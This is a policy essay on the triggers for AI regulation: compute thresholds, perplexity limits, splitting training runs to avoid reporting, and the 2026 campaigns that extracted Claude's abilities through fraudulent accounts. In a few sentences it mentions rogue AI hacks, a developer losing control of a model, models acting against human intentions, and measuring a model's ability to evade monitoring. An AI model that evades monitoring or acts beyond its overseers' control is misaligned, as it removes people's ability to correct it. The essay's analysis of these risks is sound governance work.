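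| Training the 500-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.05 × 10²⁵ |

A developer that counted only pre-training and post-training compute, as the old executive order did, would report 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stay below the EU's threshold. The EU's method also counts the compute used to generate the synthetic data, which puts the same model over the threshold. If the law also counted the training of the larger model, the total would be about four times the threshold.

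The developer could easily change some of these entries, for example by replacing its synthetic data with similar text bought from another company. The data still took compute to generate, but the developer would no longer have a record of how much. A regulator who wants to count synthetic data therefore also has to require estimates for purchased data.

### Why compute now predicts ability less well

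Even a complete count would weight every operation equally, although some are more useful than others. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. That has since changed with reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length.

Epoch AI's main example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77% at its high setting. On hard competition mathematics, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and some of o1's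 gain came from thinking longer at inference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, provides a clearer case because its researchers tested one model, R1-Zero, during training. It scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps, using about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. That fifth and the tenth in the previous case are both below the EU's one-third threshold, so a company that had applied either treatment to somebody else's model would not have become a provider under the guidelines.

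Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up in roughly four to seven months. Growth that fast can't continue once reasoning takes up most of the training compute, but it can quickly increase the share of compute missed by a count that leaves out reasoning training.

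Reward models and tools widen the gap further. OpenAI researchers credited reward models for part of their model's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Epoch AI finds that regulators don't count the compute used to build such models. Giving a model a web browser or a coding environment can improve its results without extra training. Epoch AI doubts that raising or lowering the thresholds will be enough, because nobody yet knows how much each use of compute contributes or how those uses interact.

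### Is compute still a good first filter?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House and has since joined OpenAI, thinks legislators should mostly give up on compute thresholds. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the few companies that spend the most on AI research and development. They argue that reasoning models have weakened the link between training compute and capability. They also think much of the danger lies in how a company behaves, including how it guards its models and what it does with unreleased ones, and that a rule about a single model addresses this behavior poorly.

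Heim defends compute for a more limited purpose. He and his co-authors on the JRC study accept that its correlation with capability has weakened, and they recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to track a fixed level of capability. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also rises with cost, so a threshold mostly exempts small companies. The Institute for Law & AI's article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats compute as a first filter. The JRC study also proposes that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training, which would be impossible if the threshold depended on testing the finished model.

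The models of 2025 gave both sides some support. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were far more capable than GPT-4o, but outside estimates put GPT-4o's own training above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's threshold would have covered all three. It would have missed DeepSeek's R1, which belonged in the top 20 and roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding when it came out in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that the underlying model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding a fifth for reinforcement learning brings the total to about 4 × 10²⁴, under half the threshold. By June 2025, public estimates had put more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, including some that did not belong in the top 20, such as the original GPT-4, which newer models had long since overtaken.

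The American threshold did worse in 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. SB 53 also counts compute used for later modifications, so some of the models may still exceed its threshold. But if the best models can fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold no longer identifies frontier models. Anthropic could remain a regulated developer because of one larger model, but its duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not cover the smaller ones.

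Lowering California's compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would fix part of this. The law would then probably cover most of the Claude models that McCandlish described, although it might still miss a future model like R1. Ball's objection about company conduct would remain. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hacks involving OpenAI's systems. The compute threshold may not have been the reason, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. For instance, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

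A compute threshold therefore still works for deciding which developers must tell a regulator their plans, if it is low enough to include efficient developers and the reporting duty is light enough that developers included unnecessarily can tolerate it. Falling below the threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Money, company size and capability tests

Revenue is easy to verify, but it measures success with customers. A laboratory with billions in investment but no product could train a model far above 10²⁶ FLOP and still avoid California's heavier duties.

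Spending is a closer measure of what a developer can build. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, vetoed in 2024, would have covered some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. It would have valued compute at average cloud market prices, so a company with its own chips could not have lowered the figure by charging itself less. The dollar limit would have risen each year with inflation. But compute has been getting cheaper, so $10 million buys more fine-tuning every year, and the limit would gradually have exempted stronger models.

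The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists company-level triggers alongside a threshold for training above 10²⁶ FLOP. These triggers are a valuation over $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, over $500 million a year in AI research spending or in revenue from AI, and more than 500 AI employees. A developer can't avoid them by using less compute in one training run, and they also cover models kept for internal use. However, they can cover large firms that do nothing dangerous, and they give firms a reason to put risky work in a separate small company.

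California may add a trigger based on what companies do. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies and for power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such a cap would depend on how much of the work of building new models AI does, regardless of the amount of compute used.

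Capability tests measure the danger most directly, because officials can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or can itself break into computers. An index that combines many tests is harder to distort than any single benchmark. On one such index, the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Researchers at Epoch AI also combine the index with compute data to estimate how much of the improvement came from better software, which a compute threshold misses.

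But tests come late, because a developer has to train most or all of a model before anybody can test it. By then the developer has spent the money and has the model on its servers. Tests also find only the abilities that testers manage to draw out, and a model can gain more afterwards from better tools.

### Limiting perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a measure that lies between compute and capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text, and gave OpenAI's own figures as a first step. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested Pachocki's measure as the yardstick. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Under their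 proposal, a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

To calculate it, researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, is:

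loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both, so a limit on capability would be a loss that a laboratory agrees not to go below. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises OpenAI's published figures, which run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the mathematical model 47%, and a model in Pachocki's range would give it about 50%.

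Under Pachocki's plan, each laboratory would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, because it reflects better algorithms and data. If a laboratory finds a way to train the same model with a third of the compute, the model's perplexity stays the same. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

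Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures but notes that they depend on the test text, the training data and the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Developers could remove some of this dependence by agreeing on a shared test text and reporting loss per byte instead of per token.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

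First, loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures, reported in the Chinese news article *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), show that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan. He sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the change of tokenizer in between may distort the comparison. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed almost everything OpenAI released until late 2025, but would have constrained the company in 2026, when its models' loss began to fall steeply again.

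Kaplan also argues that a developer could game perplexity at almost no cost, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was no weaker. Heim claimed in 2024 that compute has an advantage as a measure because cutting it usually weakens the model. If Kaplan is right, perplexity lacks this advantage, which would also change the forecast of who moves. Cutting a large training run to fit under a compute cap can cost a frontier laboratory hundreds of millions of dollars, which deters it from doing so. Under a limit on loss, even the laboratory with the most ambitious plans could comply at almost no cost. An independent auditor with a secret test text could catch false reports, but if a developer had trained its model to predict text badly, the auditor would only confirm the worse score.

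Kaplan's remaining objection is that if laboratories limit only pre-training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This shift would weaken the limit and could also replace one source of danger with a worse one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another point from Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could spend the pause finding better ways to train. Their first models after the limit rose might then be a bigger jump than the ones it had delayed.

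Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and track three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. California wants the power to cap something close to the last of these. All three are more closely related to the danger than a count of operations is, but nobody can measure them until a model exists. A limit based on them therefore needs a rule for what happens when a model exceeds it, including whether the developer may keep using that model internally while the safeguards are being improved.

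## Deciding when parts of a training run count as one

Before anyone can add up the compute used to train a model, somebody has to decide which calculations belong together. A test of the finished model doesn't require this decision, because its result doesn't depend on how many data centres the developer used. A developer can split a training run over time, by saving a half-trained model and continuing later under another account or with another cloud company. It can also split a run across sites, by having chips in many places work on the same model at once.

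Either kind of splitting can keep every piece below a threshold that the whole would exceed. If cloud companies must report any job above 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer can train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trigger no report by running three jobs of 4 × 10²⁴ with three different companies. Similarly, if owners must register any cluster above a certain speed, a developer with many smaller clusters has nothing to register, whatever their combined speed.

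Splitting a training run does not usually change a developer's duties under the laws on models. The EU counts compute cumulatively, so the developer with three jobs must still notify the AI Office. But if regulators rely on cloud companies or a register of clusters to learn who is training what, they may never find out about the run. The developer can lawfully avoid the cloud or cluster rule by splitting the run, but it breaks the EU's rule if it does not notify the AI Office.

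### The $10,000 cash report

American banks have dealt with a similar problem since 1972, when a Treasury regulation required them to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day and identify the people involved. A customer with $18,000 in cash can try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 today and $9,000 tomorrow. The government has responded with a rule for adding transactions together and has made it a separate crime to split them to avoid a report.

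The Treasury introduced the aggregation rule in 1987, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by GAO, Congress's investigative agency. Under the current rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank treats several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The total includes transactions at all of the bank's US branches, but not those at other banks or on other days.

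Congress had made structuring a crime the year before. Structuring means arranging cash transactions to evade the report, and the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The offence is much broader than the aggregation rule. It covers any amount, at any number of banks, over any number of days, according to *Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners. The customer with $18,000 triggers no cash report, because FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, does not require banks to add up deposits from different days. But the customer has committed a crime if they waited until the next day to avoid the report.

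A bank statement does not show a customer's purpose. The examiners' manual warns that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday may have done nothing wrong. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the inspector general who audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that IRS criminal investigators generally seized money because of the pattern of deposits, before asking the owners about it. In 91% of the 278 sampled cases where auditors could determine the source of the money, it was legal. Many of the owners ran restaurants, petrol stations or jewellery shops. The IRS largely stopped pursuing legally earned money in 2014. FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators later told banks that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report.

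Evidence on whether the cash reports are useful is mixed. Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million in the ten years to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. The IRS, one of the few agencies that record whether a report led to anything, started only about 35 cases a year from them. Yet GAO estimates from a survey that 91% of agencies with direct access consider the reports important. Agencies mostly use them to look up people they are already investigating, and about 64% could have worked just as efficiently from suspicious activity reports. ABA Banking Journal notes that more than 87% of the criminal investigations that the IRS recommended for prosecution over two years had a related bank filing, but that figure includes suspicious activity reports and does not show that the filing helped.

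A threshold also has value that the number of reports investigators open doesn't measure. Many officials told GAO that criminals change their behaviour to avoid the report, which makes them easier to catch in other ways. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring a year from 2019 to 2023. An AI threshold could work similarly, since a developer that splits up a run for no technical reason may attract more attention than one that files a notice.

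The $10,000 figure has not changed in more than fifty years. If it had risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that this would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is now considering higher thresholds and may take account of how long a bank has known its customer. A fixed compute threshold would likewise cover more developers each year as compute gets cheaper.

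### Compute structuring

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, borrow the banking term "structuring" and define "compute structuring" as splitting or modifying computing jobs to avoid regulation. In the simplest form, a developer runs a series of jobs, each starting from the partly trained model the previous one produced. The training hardly changes, so the developer loses little by splitting it. Seferis and Fist also consider jobs that run side by side and exchange updates, and jobs that developers disguise as something else.

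A cloud company knows which chips a customer has reserved and for how long, so it can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have run. It also records who the customer is, how much electricity the machines use, and how much data moves between them and in and out of the data centre. It does not collect the customer's code or training data, because that would violate their privacy. It can therefore estimate how much compute a job used, but it can't easily tell whether the job started with a new model or one already partly trained on another company's machines.

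Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body, using code numbers instead of names. Whoever holds the records would add together a customer's jobs that might be training if they ran one after another, or if they ran in parallel and exchanged a lot of data. If the total passed the legal threshold, somebody would investigate. This requires tracking jobs much smaller than the threshold, so for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations Seferis and Fist suggest looking at jobs from 10²⁴ upwards.

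They would also flag customers for speed alone. They assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, so they would set the speed limit low enough that a frontier run under it would take at least three years. Spreading 10²⁶ FLOP over three years takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which 1,100 H100s can do at full speed. The system would therefore flag any customer that used more than 1,100 H100s, even for a week, as possibly training a model. With the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would fall to about 110 chips.

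Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they think an unnecessary inspection is a small burden, and because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. But many companies far from the frontier can rent 110 chips. An inspection is much milder than a seizure, but the IRS cases show the danger of treating a pattern as proof.

Seferis and Fist did not test the proposal on real jobs. It depends on cloud companies in rival countries sharing records, and it works less well for developers with their own data centres, which have no outside company to report them. Seferis and Fist also say it would fail if developers could train parts of a frontier model at separate sites that exchange almost no data.

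### Training across many sites

The chips in a cluster normally exchange corrections to the model after almost every step. In low-communication training, groups of chips train their own copies of the model for many steps before averaging the changes, so the connections between sites can be much slower. The early experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss used models with up to a billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that by May 2026, the largest published run with the leading family of methods had produced Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters. That run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

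Developers have good reasons to split training across sites. It may be easier to find two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one, and universities could pool their small collections of chips. Dean Ball gave these examples in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional written after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. He also warned that if a customer-identification rule had a compute threshold for each facility, anyone who wanted to avoid the rule would know how small to keep each site's share of the training.

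Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated the cost of training large models using only clusters too small to require registration under any current or proposed rule. The strictest proposal would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. Splitting a run to avoid registration is therefore cheap for smaller runs and very expensive for larger ones, because training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows.

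These figures extrapolate far beyond what developers have published. The largest published run used less than half the compute of the cheapest of the three cases and about 1/200 of that of the most expensive. Rahman is confident that split training can cross the thresholds, but considers the precise values very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimates also assume a run of about two years, which a developer might accept under a treaty that slowed everyone down. At the current pace of progress, Rahman puts the sensible maximum at about four and a half months, and a developer would need more hardware to finish in that time.

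Whether a developer would pay these prices depends on the rule. Rahman estimates that a split run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much as a run in one place, so splitting adds about $20 million of the $31 million. A developer would not pay an extra $20 million to avoid a $5 million reporting duty, but it might well do so to get around a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, since a run at ten times a banned limit was worth up to $140 million to the developer in the earlier forecast.

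Rahman considers chip tracking a strong countermeasure because split training is inefficient and so needs more chips in total. But most chips already in use lack the features needed to report their location. Whistleblower programmes should also work well, because a developer with hundreds of sites needs many staff, any of whom could report it. Both measures are less effective against a state than against a company. Rahman also wants owners to register clusters that exceed a limit on either memory or speed, because the memory at a site restricts the size of the model it can train. Adding the memory limit would raise the cost of an unregistered 10²⁵ run by about half.

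Rahman recommends against capping internet speeds, which would burden ordinary households without stopping a determined developer, and against monitoring internet traffic, which is mostly encrypted. Seferis and Fist are more hopeful about monitoring traffic. They argue that even if communication were cut a thousandfold, a frontier run would still exchange a lot of data at regular intervals, while a normal training job should exchange none with the outside world. The disagreement is partly about who monitors the traffic, since a cloud company already knows that a customer is using AI chips and an internet provider does not. Seferis and Fist concede that a hundred small jobs would be harder to detect than ten large ones.

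### Rules for adding the pieces together

An aggregation rule has to specify what two pieces of computing must have in common before a regulator adds them together. The rule could require that they have the same owner, contribute to the same model, run on chips joined by a fast network link, or take place within the same period.

Adding up by owner means totalling everything that a company and its affiliates run. Regulators can work from bills and company records, and a developer gains nothing by opening several accounts. It is hard to decide when two companies are really one, but banks already have to do this. Under FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), a bank presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they have the same owner. The bank can drop that presumption if, for example, they share staff and an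 address, or one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. If two businesses that are not independent deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports $11,000.

This rule burdens honest organisations with many unrelated projects. A university could cross a compute threshold because dozens of its departments each trained a small model. Banks have run into the same problem with cash reports. One bank told GAO about reports with more than 750 parties, and some investigators said large combined reports could mix up unrelated people and make the money harder to trace.

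Adding up by lineage means counting all the compute that went into a model and into the earlier models it was built from. Of the four methods, this one tracks the danger most closely, because a model's abilities carry over when somebody continues its training. But honest developers would have to keep a compute log for every model and pass it on with the parameters. The rule also needs an exemption for light fine-tuning, like the EU's one-third rule. Because cloud companies can't see where a model came from, regulators have to trust the log or audit it.

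A rule based on network links counts chips as one cluster if the connections between them are fast enough. Reporting rules under Executive Order 14110 took this approach, covering clusters with links faster than 300 gigabits a second and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. An owner can easily check whether a cluster qualifies. But such a rule can burden a commercial data centre whose customers share a network for unrelated work, and it misses sites that train a model together over slower links.

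A time window limits how far back the total goes. Banks add up one day's transactions, but a window for training would have to last a year or more, since Seferis and Fist allow 18 months for a run and Rahman allows about two years. Longer windows include more unrelated work and require customers and cloud companies to keep records for longer. An owner rule with no window would eventually cover anyone who used compute steadily.

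The table compares two of these rules for a pair of imaginary developers, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The owner rule has a 12-month window.

| Developer's work | Total by owner over 12 months | Total by model lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A trains one model in stages of 4, 4 and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in months 1, 7 and 14 | 8 × 10²⁴ (below) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (above) |
| Developer B trains six unrelated models in a year, at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each | 1.2 × 10²⁵ (above) | 2 × 10²⁴ per model (below) |

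The owner rule misses A's large model but includes B's small ones. An 18-month window would catch A, but if B kept training at the same rate, its total would rise to 1.8 × 10²⁵. The lineage rule classifies both cases correctly, as long as A keeps an honest log.

A regulator could therefore base the legal duty on lineage and use the owner total only to decide whom to question. The total that triggers questions would have to be set below the legal threshold, perhaps at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 12 months, so that A would be questioned too. B could answer by producing its logs, and investigators could compare A's logs with its cloud bills. Legislators could also make it an offence to split a run in order to hide it, as they did for cash transactions. Prosecutors should then need evidence of that purpose beyond the split itself, because a developer may have split the run only to find enough electricity.

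## Dealing with distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs

An accurate log of a model's lineage can still leave out much of the compute behind its abilities if the developer used distillation. The student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model but reuses none of the teacher's parameters, so a rule that adds up compute by tracing reused parameters leaves out the teacher's training compute.

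### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every token that could come next. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) at some point in a text, and the student gives it q(v), the student's loss at that point is:

loss = −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the student to lower the loss, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 70%, "nurse" 20% and "surgeon" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is about 0.89, and a perfect match would lower it to 0.80. Training on this one word position gives the student information about how plausible all three continuations are.

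A student that sees only the teacher's text learns less from each word than one that also sees the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher wrote "doctor" and the student gave that word a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and training raises the student's probability for "doctor". Over enough text, the teacher's words appear in proportion to its probabilities, so the student can learn much the same thing from more examples. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes both methods. Outsiders usually have to work from text because AI companies don't give customers the full probabilities, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The most sought-after text is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer. Most companies hide it for that reason,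 according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 shows how little distillation adds to a compute count. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on text generated by R1, including a 32-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on this text once takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Generating the text took another 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the EU would count as compute used for synthetic data. Together they add 0.03% to the roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Alibaba had already used for pre-training.

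The student's total excludes the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train R1. It would be the same even if DeepSeek had trained R1 on a hundred times as much text.

### Own models, licensed use and extraction

Most distillation is legitimate. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. According to Epoch AI, Meta did this with the smaller Llama 4 models. A regulator can ask the company how much compute the larger model took, because the company has the records for both models.

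Companies can also distil somebody else's model with permission. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that OpenAI sells business customers tools for doing this, and that some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow it too. Outsiders can also see the full probabilities an open-weight model assigns to its possible outputs.

Extraction is distillation without permission. The customer breaks the provider's terms of service, which commonly forbid using a model's answers to build a competitor, or gets around a regional ban on access. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Breaking such terms is usually a matter of contract, but CNAS, a Washington think tank, thinks that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud.

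A law against distilling a model without permission protects the owner of the teacher model and may slow a foreign rival. It doesn't fix the compute threshold, because the student's training compute understates its capabilities by the same amount whether or not its developer had permission. A student model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if it was licensed.

### The extraction campaigns of 2026

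In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories mainly sought Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

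OpenAI had made similar accusations in a memo to a House committee earlier that month. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but, according to CNAS, did not say who was behind it.

The US government responded in April. In a memorandum, the White House described deliberate campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China, and promised to help American companies defend themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct officials to identify and punish the companies responsible. Lawfare reports that the State Department also sent a formal protest to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

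The reported volume then rose sharply. In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The figures in the table cover different periods, so they are not a ranking by rate.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
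|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | None | No figure |

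These counts come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. They also exclude whatever Anthropic failed to detect. Some of the exchanges were not for distillation, since Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backed the accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory on the campaigns. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. Ten days later, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. OpenAI has also announced that it cut off access, according to the Japanese news report *米当局、中国AI6社が米国製AIを「産業規模で蒸留」と警告 OpenAIとアンソロピックも遮断を公表* (春夏冬, 2026).

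The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime and who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

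### How much ability a student gains

The 32-billion-parameter student came close to R1. According to Epoch AI, R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, while the student scored 72.6% and 62.1%. Smaller students did worse, scoring 55.5% and 49.1% at 7 billion parameters and 28.9% and 33.8% at 1.5 billion. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, and that version scored only 47% on the competition.

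*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested commercial models as teachers for a much weaker student, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The student scored 3.43% after training on school mathematics questions with only their answers, and between 52% and 55% after training with worked solutions from Gemini, Claude and GPT models. It had scored below 1% before any training, so part of this gain may have come just from learning to work in steps. On a harder mathematics test, the worked solutions raised its score from 11.25% to between 12% and 16%.

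Learning from a strong teacher can also make a student model worse. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), published in November, students wrote their own answers to programming problems and learned from a teacher's scores for each token. When the teacher was a further-trained version of the student, the student's reasoning stayed stable. With two teachers that were less like the student, the number of problems on which it earned any credit fell from 70 to about 50, and its best-of-five score fell from 15.1 to between 8.0 and 9.1. This method requires the teacher's probabilities, so the results provide little direct evidence about extraction through text, but Lambert reports similar surprises with that kind of extraction.

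None of these experiments measures what the Chinese laboratories gained. To find out, somebody would have to train a frontier model twice, once with the extracted text and once without it. CNAS estimates this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the text nor the base models.

Those who think distillation explains much of China's pace therefore rely on indirect evidence. The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of extracted data. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market were unlikely to have invested so much in a technique that didn't work. It also cites Chinese researchers who say their industry depends on distillation. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges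 than the campaigns collected, but it gives no numbers.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek's R1 and V3 learned from, even though R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of them. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list cannot explain how the original R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1.

Lambert thinks the laboratories' own work matters more than distillation. In February he estimated that the exchanges Anthropic had reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly MiniMax's, which was enough to improve post-training meaningfully. But he argued that a laboratory still has to work out how to use such data, and that reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which another model cannot supply. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but that judgement does not apply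 to the 12 million that Anthropic later counted in two weeks.

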